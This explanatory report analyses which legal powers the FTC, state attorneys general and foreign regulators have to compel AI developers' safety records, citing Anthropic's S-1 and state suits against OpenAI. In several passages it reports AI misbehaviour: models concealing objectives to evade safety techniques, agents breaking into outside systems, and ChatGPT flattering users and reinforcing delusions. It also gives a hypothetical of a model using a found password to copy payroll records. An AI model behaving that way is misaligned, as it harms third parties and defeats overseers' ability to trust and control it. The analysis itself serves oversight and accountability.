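Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October, the day the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. The risk factors section, which lists what could go wrong for the company, takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Anthropic wrote in this section that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It also warned that it could face product liability, negligence, consumer protection and failure-to-warn claims over what its models and agents do, and acknowledged that courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service.

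Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company wrote that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. Claude also writes a growing share of the company's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment.

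Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next base model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of model weights. It warned that similar pauses could let competitors pull ahead.

By late October the public had therefore learned more about Anthropic's safety problems from its share offering than from the FTC's investigation. Securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to disclose its important risks, while the FTC keeps the documents it obtains through a CID confidential. But a developer that stays private files no prospectus, and Anthropic chose the wording of the one it filed. For example, only someone with the underlying records, which the FTC can now demand, can check its statement that the models in the four break-ins did not try to evade human oversight.

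Describing a danger to investors at length also gives Anthropic some legal protection, because it would be hard to accuse the company of hiding that danger, at least in a case brought on behalf of customers who read investor filings. But the FTC could still compare the prospectus with what Anthropic told ordinary users at the same time. If the marketing was much more reassuring, the prospectus would be useful evidence against the company.

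### Is the FTC singling out Anthropic?

Anthropic also warned investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It wrote that it might face enforcement that similar rivals did not. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the possibilities Anthropic listed include investigations, selective application of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. The company did not name President Trump, and said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

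Lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from later claims that it hid something, so they include dangers that may never arise. The warning is therefore not evidence that the FTC has treated Anthropic unfairly, but there are reasons to take it seriously. In February Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In September Trump mocked Amodei online as a "perfect little angel". That month, however, a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld a parallel designation.

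FTC officials instead say they want to uncover dangers to consumers and that existing law is sufficient to do so. According to 杨, a senior official insisted that the investigation should not get in the way of American dominance in AI, and that the agency was not telling the companies to stop or change anything. Trump, who has repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax, has also said the government can use existing laws against AI companies for harm they cause.

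Ferguson has added a reason that is harder to separate from politics. In a television interview on 20 September, he said that the two companies should not be able to come to Washington, spread panic and ask for rules that they could meet and smaller rivals could not, which he described as building a "moat". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also questioned that month whether AI companies sincerely wanted safety rules while they were seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit development. Both are proper concerns for the head of an agency that enforces competition law. But asking the government for regulation is protected speech, and in the Media Matters case the court treated Ferguson's public remarks as evidence of retaliation.

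Ferguson, who heads the FTC, also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force. In October, days before the FTC sent its demands, the group publicly accused Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems and told all AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them.

On the available evidence, a claim that the 14 October demand was retaliatory looks weak. OpenAI received a demand on the same day, both companies had admitted to serious break-ins, and Ferguson directed his remarks about a moat at both of them. If the investigation started in the summer, it also began before he made those remarks.

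The demand for testimony is more open to question. Curi thought the focus on Anthropic appeared to support the company's warning, since the FTC had confirmed demanding testimony only from Anthropic, on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. The timing could be a coincidence, because demands for testimony often follow demands for documents. But two weeks is quick, and the FTC may not have had many documents to ask about by then. Agents from developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic had also broken into outside systems, but the FTC has not named any other developer that received a demand for documents. A list of the other people the FTC has ordered to testify would show whether Anthropic's executives are being treated differently, but the agency has declined to provide one.

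## What can state attorneys general and consumer authorities abroad compel?

By the end of October 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, while the FTC was still gathering evidence. State consumer protection statutes let attorneys general issue their own civil investigative demands (CIDs) before suing.

These statutes differ, so what a developer has to disclose depends partly on which state is investigating. In Texas, for example, Attorney General Ken Paxton can issue demands under two very different laws. One is a general consumer law from 1973, and the other is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which legislators passed in 2025 and which took effect in January 2026.

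### The general consumer law in Texas

The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act does not mention AI. *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.60*, published by Public.Law, allows the attorney general's consumer protection division to order a company to file a sworn report if the division has reason to believe that the company has broken the act, is breaking it or is about to. The division can also order a report if it reasonably believes that an investigation would be in the public interest, and it can question anyone under oath in connection with the suspected violation. Because the division can act before a violation occurs, it could ask an AI developer about a model's safety claims before launch.

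The division can demand documents under a neighbouring section, reproduced in Justia's *Section 17.61. Civil Investigative Demand* (2025). It can send a demand to anyone it believes may hold relevant material. The demand must state the law and general subject under investigation, and it can ask only for documents that a party to a Texas lawsuit could obtain. A company that objects has 20 days, or until the documents are due if that is sooner, to ask a state judge to narrow the demand or set it aside. A company must take objections to an FTC demand to the FTC first, so a developer would reach a judge sooner in Texas.

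Texas can serve a demand in person outside the state only on someone who "has engaged in conduct in violation" of the act, which could matter for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Read literally, this makes the attorney general assume the violation he is trying to investigate. A developer with many Texan customers probably couldn't rely on this wording for long to resist a demand. An outside evaluator such as METR has a much better argument, since nobody accuses it of misleading Texans.

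### What the Texas AI law adds

TRAIGA works differently from the start. The attorney general must run a web page where consumers can complain about violations of the act, and he can issue a CID once a complaint arrives. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out that a single complaint is enough and that he does not need reasonable suspicion. The act, which the legislature passed as the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, then lists what he may request from the company named in the complaint:

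- a high-level description of the AI system's purpose, intended use, deployment context and benefits;
- a description of the type of data that went into programming or training it;
- high-level descriptions of the categories of data it takes in and of the outputs it produces;
- any metrics the company uses to evaluate its performance;
- any known limitations;
- a high-level description of how the company monitors the system after deployment and what safeguards it gives users;
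- any other relevant documentation that the investigation reasonably requires.

A developer could answer most of these requests with paragraphs from its system card. The requests for metrics and known limitations would reveal more, because the legislature did not confine them to high-level descriptions, but even these two probably do not cover a dangerous-capability evaluation. A safeguard that fails one time in fifty fits the word "limitation" fairly well, whereas a model's skill at breaking into computers is a capability, and calling it a limitation would stretch the word.

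For anything else, the attorney general would need the last item, which he could use only to find out whether someone had violated TRAIGA. The act forbids private companies from developing or deploying AI that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It also covers intentional discrimination, systems built solely to infringe constitutional rights, and certain sexual material. A developer whose model hacks an outside company during a test, against the developer's wishes, breaks none of these rules.

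Where the act applies, the attorney general can demand documents, written answers and oral testimony under a procedure that TRAIGA borrows from the state's antitrust law. Justia's *Section 15.10. Civil Investigative Demands* (2023) shows that a person who hides, destroys or falsifies documents to avoid a demand can spend up to a year in jail. If a company challenges a demand, the judge must presume that the attorney general acted in good faith unless there is evidence otherwise.

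Before suing, though, he must notify the company of the violation and wait 60 days. He cannot sue if the company fixes the problem in that time and sends him a written statement with supporting documents. He also cannot collect a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. He could apparently still ask a judge to forbid further violations involving such a system, since the exception mentions only penalties.

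One of TRAIGA's defences bars courts from finding a company liable for a violation it discovered through testing, including red-teaming. Developers in Texas therefore have less reason to avoid thorough testing for fear of creating evidence against themselves. The defence might also protect a company that found a fault, recorded it and carried on without fixing it, because the act does not expressly require a fix.

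Paxton has so far preferred the older law for his biggest AI case. He sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October 2026 under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a state law on children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). Under TRAIGA he would have had to give OpenAI 60 days' notice and prove that it intended the harm. The Deceptive Trade Practices Act lets him argue that OpenAI sold a product that "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability".

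### Florida, then eight states at once

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of unfair and deceptive practices and of creating a public nuisance. It contrasts OpenAI's advertising, which showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and reassured parents that it was safe for teenagers, with cases in which people came to harm. One is the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where a student killed two people and injured six, allegedly minutes after asking ChatGPT how to operate his gun. Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026) reports that OpenAI insists ChatGPT was not responsible for the shooting and only provided factual information.

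On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own state courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states coordinated, and their main claims are similar. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion so that people would trust it and keep talking, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others.

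*Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) describes a 73-page complaint that goes beyond the chatbot to cite this year's escapes by OpenAI's agents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state is asking for fines of $10,000 per violation, doubled where the victim was elderly or disabled. It has also asked the court to halt tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors have confirmed that the safeguards work, and to ban self-improving models until the company can show that they will act in line with human values. Florida had made a similar request in September, asking a court to halt ChatGPT's development during its case.

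A judge in Faulkner County, Arkansas, is unlikely to grant all this, because Arkansas's law protects consumers from deceptive trade practices, and the tests that worry the state presumably take place far away and involve models that no Arkansan can buy. A settlement that gave monitors a limited role could still be valuable for oversight. Monitors cannot confirm that safeguards work without seeing internal test results, so they would get regular access to records that the state could otherwise obtain only one demand at a time.

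OpenAI's public response has focused mostly on children. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, but concedes that no system can be perfect. It wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it would keep sharing details of incidents involving its AI.

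The states have a recent success to imitate. In August, Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars over children's safety on its social media platforms. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts the amount at $18 billion, while *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) puts it at $16.7 billion. Politics may also play a part in Texas, where Elon Musk, whose own AI business competes with OpenAI, was backing Paxton's campaign for the US Senate (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*).

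### What the complaints rest on

A state that had already used its investigative powers on OpenAI might be expected to quote the company's internal documents. Florida mostly does not. Its lawyers write that they know OpenAI's public statements at first hand and allege everything else "upon information and belief", the usual phrase for things that a party believes but does not claim to know directly. The phrase does not rule out compelled documents, but the footnotes point elsewhere:

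- **OpenAI's own publications:** web pages, LinkedIn posts and advertisements.
- **Journalism:** above all a *New Yorker* article about Altman, for which the reporters interviewed more than a hundred people, and a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations.
- **Research:** academic studies of chatbots' effects on teenagers, patients and students.
- **Users' records:** chat logs, many of them quoted from lawsuits by bereaved families.
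- **Another company's case:** diary entries by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Of these, users' records best show what ChatGPT did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the logs of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had convinced that he was making a mathematical breakthrough. Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Florida had another source of logs. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, describes a separate criminal investigation that began after prosecutors reviewed chat logs.

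Chat logs reveal little about what OpenAI knew. In the announcement, the attorney general accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, but the complaint's account of its inner workings comes largely from former insiders who spoke to the press. They may well be right, but some of them fell out with Altman, and a judge would give far more weight to the warnings themselves. The attorney general could have requested those through a civil investigative demand (CID).

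The Arkansas complaint seems to have a similar basis. Attorney General Tim Griffin says that OpenAI "knew ChatGPT had significant risks and limitations", which is a claim about the company's state of mind. But nothing in Stan's account suggests that Arkansas had forced OpenAI to hand over documents, and OpenAI itself had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Arkansas may be holding internal records back for later, but more probably it sued first and hopes to get them through the lawsuit.

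### How a lawsuit makes records public

The public can usually read a complaint as soon as a state files it, and a state that has investigated first can include records it compelled. The attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023 had spent about two years collecting the company's documents. Their joint federal complaint quoted so much confidential material that the first public version was heavily redacted. About a month later the court released a version with most of the redactions removed, which showed what Meta's staff had written to each other about users under 13.

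Discovery produces far more material, but the public sees little of it. A company normally gets a protective order that lets it mark documents "confidential", and opposing lawyers may then use them only for the case. Judges rarely check each marking unless someone objects.

Documents mostly become public when a lawyer attaches them to an important motion or shows them to a jury. A company then has to give the judge a specific reason to seal them, and embarrassment is not enough. Brockman's diary came out this way. In May 2026 he had to read entries aloud at the trial of Musk's case, including the line "Making the money for us sounds great and all." Florida was quoting it by 1 June. OpenAI faces about 80 injury and state lawsuits by Chat GPT Is Eating the World's unofficial count, so a document that surfaces in one case can quickly become evidence in the others.

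Texas and Florida also restrict secrecy where public safety is at stake. Under Rule 76a of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure, judges presume that court records are open, and the rule extends to some unfiled discovery documents if they concern a probable danger to public health or safety. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids judges from concealing a "public hazard", but it is difficult to apply to frontier AI because it defines a hazard as something that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". Records of ChatGPT's conversations with suicidal teenagers could qualify, but an evaluation showing that an unreleased model gives good advice on pathogens would not, because the model has not yet hurt anyone.

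Some material would stay secret under any of these rules. In Texas, the attorney general cannot show a court trade secrets obtained through a consumer law demand unless the judge approves and the company has had notice. A sensible judge would also seal a transcript containing instructions for a weapon, but could still release the test's date and score and the emails about the test.

Settlements before trial keep the most out of public view, because the documents normally stay with the lawyers, who may have to return or destroy them. But states can bargain for publication, as Minnesota did in its 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies, which had to keep millions of pages of internal records open to the public. The states suing OpenAI could ask for the same, though a company facing dozens of private plaintiffs would probably pay much more to avoid it.

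### Limits on state demands

States cannot always share what they learn with each other. Under the Texas consumer law, only authorised employees of the attorney general's office may see the documents it has demanded, unless the company consents or a court finds good cause. The procedure that TRAIGA borrows also lets the attorney general share material with Texan and federal officials, but it does not mention officials from other states. Paxton could not simply pass OpenAI's records to Griffin in Arkansas. The FTC is freer to share what it collects with state enforcers that promise confidentiality, so it would be better placed to coordinate a joint investigation.

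Companies can also now challenge some state demands in federal court before a state judge has enforced them. The case that established this began in 2023, when New Jersey's attorney general ordered First Choice Women's Resource Centers, which runs anti-abortion pregnancy centres, to hand over donors' personal details. First Choice sued in federal court, arguing that the demand would frighten donors away. Federal judges had disagreed about whether such a case could go ahead. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke discusses *Google v. Hood* (2016), in which the Fifth Circuit held that a company had to wait until a state court had enforced a demand that carried no penalty without a court order.

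On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for First Choice. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the Court held that the demand had already injured the group's right of association, which was enough to let it sue. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a demand for private donor information can discourage people from associating with a group even if it involves disclosure "only to government officials" (quoted in Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers*, 2026). A promise of confidentiality therefore does not remove this deterrent.

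Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* stresses that the justices decided only that First Choice could bring its case. They did not rule on whether the demand was valid. In June, First Choice asked a federal judge in New Jersey to block the demand, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026).

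The ruling will probably help AI developers less than it helps advocacy groups. A log of an agent's attack on another company's servers doesn't identify donors, and a developer would struggle to explain how handing it over discourages anyone from speaking. A demand for the instructions that shape a chatbot's political answers would be easier to challenge, because a developer could argue that they are its own expression. An evaluator like METR could also object if a state asked who funded it. A recipient with a plausible claim of this kind would have good reason to choose federal court, particularly in Texas, where a state judge must start by presuming that the attorney general is acting in good faith.

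The federal government is another obstacle. President Trump's order of December 2025, which led to the FTC's proposed policy statement, also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had already addressed the risk to federal funding in a statement he filed with the Texas Legislature's bill when he signed it in June 2025. He said that if federal law ended up barring states from enforcing AI rules, he would tell state agencies to make sure that "federal funding will not be compromised".

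A presidential order cannot repeal a state statute, so TRAIGA remains in force unless Congress or a court overrides it. It is much more vulnerable to federal challenge than the 1973 Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which covers businesses generally, from used car dealers to chatbot companies. To stop Paxton from using the 1973 act against OpenAI, a federal lawyer would have to argue that AI companies deserve an exemption from the ordinary law against misleading customers.

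### Authorities outside the United States

European consumer authorities can enter a company's premises to examine and copy records and ask staff to explain them, a power the FTC lacks in consumer cases. A 2017 European Union regulation on cooperation between these authorities requires every member country to give its authority this power, along with the powers to demand documents and data from anyone and to make test purchases under a cover identity. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority has since April 2025 been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

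These powers are best suited to finding out what a company told its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have subsidiaries in Ireland, where inspectors might find marketing plans and complaints. The training logs and incident reviews are presumably in California, where Irish officials cannot carry out inspections, so an authority that wanted them would have to rely on the threat of a fine.

The Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. Its lawyers will be able to demand documents once the case reaches discovery, as lawyers in Arkansas or Texas can. But Canadian courts automatically bar each side from using the other's discovery documents outside the case, even without a protective order, so OpenAI's records would normally stay private there until a lawyer used them in open court.

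## Which internal safety records can be compelled, and what would each one show?

OpenAI and Anthropic presumably keep most of their internal safety records in California, where a civil investigative demand (CID) from the FTC can reach them. Congress excluded hardly any kind of record. *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 57b–1* of the U.S. Code requires the FTC only to describe each class of relevant material clearly enough for the recipient to identify it. A lawyer drafting a demand therefore mainly has to decide which records would reveal a severe danger. The records that are easiest to get often reveal little about danger. The model itself would reveal the most, but it is the hardest to get.

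### Training records and test results

The FTC asked OpenAI about its training data in 2023, so developers would expect questions about it again. They would object mainly to the volume, because a frontier model's training data can run to trillions of words. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search training data on computers that OpenAI controlled, and FTC staff could accept a similar arrangement. Staff would usually learn more from shorter documents, such as the list of sources, the rules for filtering them and the criteria for rewarding the model's behaviour.

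Filtering rules would show whether the developer had tried to remove material such as papers on making pathogens more transmissible. Reward criteria might show that training had favoured models that finished a task by bypassing a restriction, which would make a later break-in much less surprising. But even the developer cannot determine a model's abilities from its training data, so these records are better evidence of how careful the developer was than of how dangerous its model is.

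Dangerous-capability evaluations are much more relevant. The developer would probably object that results from versions it never sold are irrelevant, or that some transcripts are too dangerous to copy.

Staff can find evaluations that a developer left out of its system card by demanding a list of every test anyone ran on the model and comparing it with the card. Someone at the company must swear that the list is complete. Suppose the list has 14 tests and the card describes 11. One of the missing tests crashed, another duplicated a published test, and in the third the model crossed a danger threshold. Only the third omission is suspicious, and staff would need the notes explaining why each test was dropped to tell it from the others.

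Even a complete set of test results gives only a minimum estimate of what a model can do. The results can show that a model is able to help a novice plan an attack, but a failure to help may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

### Logs and internal messages

Ferguson's remark about audit trails suggests that logs will be central to the current investigation. The FTC explained in the Federal Register in 2012 that the electronic information it can demand includes metadata, the automatic record of who created or changed a file and when. Staff can therefore ask for an alert from a monitoring system and the time somebody first opened it.

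A developer would object to the volume of logs and to the personal details of outsiders in them, and agency staff would probably settle for samples. That is risky because a sample could miss the one session in 5,000 that matters. It would be safer to take every session that triggered an alert and a random sample of the rest.

Logs are the best evidence of what a model did, but they do not cover activity that nobody was monitoring. They are weak evidence of why the model did it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log may include that reasoning, but it does not always accurately explain the action.

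Internal messages show what people knew. A company would object that a demand for them is too broad and that some are privileged. It may also have set its chat system to delete messages automatically before the FTC contacted it. Deletion under an old policy is hard to punish, but investigators would want to know why a company changed its policy just after an incident.

FTC staff can also question the people who wrote the messages, under rules that help a witness who disagrees with the company. By law, the investigator must exclude everyone from the room except the witness, the witness's lawyer and the people recording the session. The FTC gives a transcript only to the witness. A safety researcher who brings their own lawyer can therefore describe an ignored warning without the employer listening, but one who accepts the company's lawyer loses most of that protection.

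Internal objections are easy to overrate. In a company with thousands of employees, somebody will have objected to almost any release, and most of those releases will have gone reasonably well. An objection is stronger evidence if the person who raised it predicted something specific that then happened. Investigators could also ask what became of the last ten objections, to learn whether managers usually investigated such warnings or ignored them.

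### Release decisions and outside witnesses

According to Curi, Ferguson has echoed the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. The records of a company's decision to release a system should show whether it thought the system was safe. The most useful would be a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Approval forms and minutes would show who signed, which weaknesses they knew about and what conditions they set. If the company's lawyers attended the meeting, it would probably claim privilege over parts of the minutes.

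The dates of these records matter as much as their contents. If staff wrote the safety case after managers had fixed the launch date, an investigator should suspect that they wrote it to justify the date. Records of decisions against release are just as revealing. OpenAI's records on halting GPT-6.1 Astra should show how bad a test result has to be before the company stops, which nobody can work out from the models it did release. None of these documents can prove that the company's reasoning was right, because even a careful argument may rest on a test that missed the danger.

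Evaluators such as METR, cloud providers, and contractors who rate models' answers hold some of the same information as developers. *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that governs FTC investigations, lets staff tell these potential witnesses that an otherwise secret investigation exists. The FTC can send the same request to a developer and its evaluator and compare their sworn responses. If the evaluator produces an email asking for a version of the model without safeguards and the developer does not, staff can investigate the omission.

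An evaluator could object that complying would cost too much or expose it to retaliation. Its records would be better evidence of what access the developer refused than of how dangerous the model is, because an evaluator usually sees only the versions the developer chose to share, often for a short time.

### Compute and security records

Computing records, such as job schedules, electricity bills and cloud invoices, are difficult to fake because chips cost money and use electricity. Suppose a schedule shows that 20,000 chips ran one job for 58 days, each performing 10^15 operations a second. That is about 10^26 operations in total, the level at which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. An investigator who finds such a job and no matching system card has probably found an unreleased model.

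Records of computing use can also show whether a developer kept a promise. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. Usage records would settle whether it did, which interviews cannot. A developer that had made no such promise could fairly object that how it uses its chips has nothing to do with consumers. The amount of computing used to train a model is also a poor guide to its danger, since a fairly small model trained on the right material could be more useful to an attacker than a much larger general one.

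Security records cover who can copy the model's weights, what outside testers found when they tried to break in, and which faults the company has fixed. The FTC knows this kind of evidence well from cases such as its recent order against the web host GoDaddy, which allegedly misled customers by failing to put data protections in place, leading to several breaches. Weak security at a frontier developer can also lead to severe harm, because a thief who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards. The company's best objection to handing over the records is that a list of its weaknesses would help a thief. The records would show how hard the weights are to steal, but not whether a skilled thief had already stolen them without leaving a trace.

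| Record | Does a CID reach it? | Likeliest objection | What it would show about severe risk | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and methods | Yes, if relevant to a claim or injury | Volume | Whether the developer filtered dangerous material; what behaviour it rewarded | What the finished model can do |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Yes, including unpublished ones | Irrelevance of unsold versions; hazardous contents | Dangerous abilities that testers found | Abilities they failed to bring out |
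| Incident and monitoring logs | Yes, with metadata | Volume; outsiders' personal data | What a model did and when staff noticed | Unmonitored activity; the model's reasons |
| Internal messages and dissent | Yes, and the authors can testify | Privilege; breadth | What staff knew and feared | Whether the fears were justified |
| Release decisions and safety cases | Yes | Privilege | Which risks managers accepted | Whether their reasoning was sound |
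| Contractors' and evaluators' records | Yes, directly from the holder | Cost; retaliation for speech | A second account; what access the developer refused | Anything the developer kept from them |
| Compute and security records | Yes, if relevant | Irrelevance; help to attackers | Undisclosed models; how easily a thief could take the weights | How dangerous a model is; undetected theft |
| Weights and access to the model | Arguable | No power to test; danger of theft | How the model behaves in new tests | Past decisions by staff |

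### A model that no consumer has used

The FTC can connect an unreleased model to consumers through a public claim that covers it, an injury it caused, or a later version that went on sale. A less obvious connection is the developer's internal use of the model, perhaps to write code for a product or read customers' support messages, because its mistakes can then harm consumers who never use it.

Without such a connection, the FTC would struggle to demand the records because it could not name the conduct under investigation. If an evaluation found that a model in a sealed research system could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, investigators would have their weakest claim to the records just when the results were most alarming. However, the danger to the public would also be smaller while the model stayed sealed.

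The FTC cannot simply inspect a model before launch, because Congress defined an FTC investigation as one into whether somebody "is or has been engaged" in an unfair or deceptive practice. An FTC lawyer could argue that a developer's current testing practices are unfair, or could act as soon as the first advertisement appeared, though by then the launch might be days away. The Texas consumer law, by contrast, also covers a company that is about to break it.

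Unreleased models are also difficult to use as evidence. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, called checkpoints, and a test result describes only the checkpoint tested. A model that failed a biology test in March may pass it in May after more training, and a developer could still honestly cite the March result. If the company has deleted the checkpoint, nobody can repeat the test. Outsiders may have kept examples of a released model's answers, but the only examples from an unreleased model are in the company's files. A sensible demand would require the company to identify the checkpoint behind every result and to keep the relevant checkpoints.

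### One incident, ten documents

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model's programming skills on 3 May 2027. A configuration error has left the test machines connected to the internet. The model cannot finish its task, finds a password in an old file, enters a payroll company's server and copies the records of 1,200 employees. An automatic alert goes off at 02:14. An engineer opens it at 09:30, but the team lets the tests run until the following evening.

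The incident would leave at least ten useful documents. For an investigator who wants to know what happened and what staff knew, they rank roughly as follows:

1. **The full transcript of the model's session**, with every command and the time it ran.
2. **The payroll company's server logs**, which the developer could not have edited.
3. **The alert**, with the record of who opened it at 09:30.
4. **The team's messages** from then until the tests stopped, which should explain why they continued.
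5. **The configuration file and its history of changes**, which would show who opened the connection and whether anyone checked.
6. **Earlier incident reports** on the same test system, because a repeated fault is much harder to excuse.
7. **Earlier evaluations** in which the model used stolen passwords, which would show that staff could have foreseen the danger.
8. **The internal review** that staff wrote a week later.
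9. **The slides for the board's safety committee.**
10. **The drafts of the public statement.**

The documents near the top come from machines or from people who did not yet expect an investigation, while those near the bottom come from people who knew that outsiders might read their work. The review may be honest, but its writers chose what to include, and somebody shortened it further to make the slides.

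The ranking depends on the legal theory. If the FTC suspected that the company had lied about the incident, the drafts of the public statement would move to the top, since they might show a lawyer or manager deleting the sentence about the second day of tests. Staff should read the internal review first despite its low rank, because it would name the people and systems involved and help staff frame their other requests.

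The company's lawyers might also have written a review, which would be an eleventh document. The FTC probably could not read it, but the company's log of privileged documents would show its date and recipients. If the lawyers began their review on 4 May, while the tests were still running, senior people knew about the break-in before it was over.

All ten documents concern a single session, so none would show how likely the model is to do the same thing again. To find out, somebody would have to restore the checkpoint and repeat the session, perhaps 200 times. If the model broke out in 60 of them, the developer would have a serious problem. If it never did, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or up to 15 break-ins among 1,000 agents.

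### Could a CID force a new test?

The FTC can order a company to "file written reports or answers to questions". Read alone, those words might cover a report on an experiment the company hasn't run yet, but a developer would have the stronger argument that they don't. The company has to certify that it has supplied everything in its "possession, custody, control, or knowledge", which can't include a result that doesn't exist. The statute also lets the FTC send a demand only to someone who may already have relevant material or information.

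The FTC could still order a company to do a good deal of work, such as counting how many of its last 5,000 sessions tried to reach the internet, because the answer is already in the logs. The FTC's strongest argument for demanding results that aren't already recorded comes from its rules on testimony, which require a company's representatives to testify about information "known or reasonably available" to the company. If engineers could repeat a test in an afternoon, the result is arguably available. That reading stretches the phrase, though, and the rule applies only to testimony.

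The FTC has a better argument for testing a model itself than for ordering the company to do so, because the FTC's rule on testing and sampling, read literally, covers a model's weights.

However, the word "testing" comes from the FTC's rules. The statute requires a company to produce documents "for inspection and copying or reproduction" and to "submit" tangible things. It is also unclear whether weights are tangible. When Congress added tangible things to the FTC's powers, the agency explained in its *Rules of Practice Amendments* (1995) that a "record" is a compilation of information, and it cited freedom of information rulings that computer hardware, guns and bullets were not records. By that logic, a server is a tangible thing and the weights stored on it are a record, which the FTC may inspect and copy.

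The history of the testing rule does not help the FTC much either. The FTC proposed the rule in 2012, partly so that staff could check whether companies were searching their files properly. The law firm Crowell & Moring objected that staff could use it to demand whole servers and look for anything interesting. The FTC replied that it had modelled the rule on the one for civil lawsuits and would tailor any test to the investigation. It did not rule out demanding a server, but it gave no sign that it had considered testing how software behaves. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the FTC would have to persuade a court that Congress allowed such tests.

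A developer could also point out that the FTC cannot use access orders, which let its staff examine a company's files, in consumer protection investigations. If FTC staff typed questions into an unreleased model on the company's own computers, the developer would argue that this amounts to the same kind of access. The FTC would answer that its testing rule makes no exception for this. No court appears to have decided the question for an AI model.

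The FTC's strongest legal claim is to a copy of the weights, but it would need expensive specialised computers to run them and would have to guard an extremely valuable file. Supervised sessions on the developer's machines would be cheaper and safer, but the FTC has less authority to demand them. The two sides would probably negotiate, and a developer confident in its model might agree to a week of supervised tests to avoid a fight over the weights. The FTC would be in a stronger position if it sued in federal court, because the rule for civil lawsuits expressly lets each side test the other's material.

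### Why results depend on the testers

FTC staff who read a company's evaluation learn what the company found with its own tests. Independent testers can use different ones. Workado advertised its AI-writing detector as 98% accurate, but independent testing put the figure at 53%, according to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Testers didn't need permission to try Workado's product because it was on sale. They could also test a released chatbot without permission, but only with its safeguards on.

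Several choices can make a dangerous model look safe, even if nobody cheats:

- **The number of attempts.** If a model succeeds at a hacking task 5% of the time, testers who try once will probably record a failure. Over 10 attempts the chance of at least one success is 40%, and over 50 it is 92%. A patient attacker would keep trying.
- **The safeguards.** A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a biology test. The score shows that the refusals work, but it does not reveal what a thief could get from the model after removing them.
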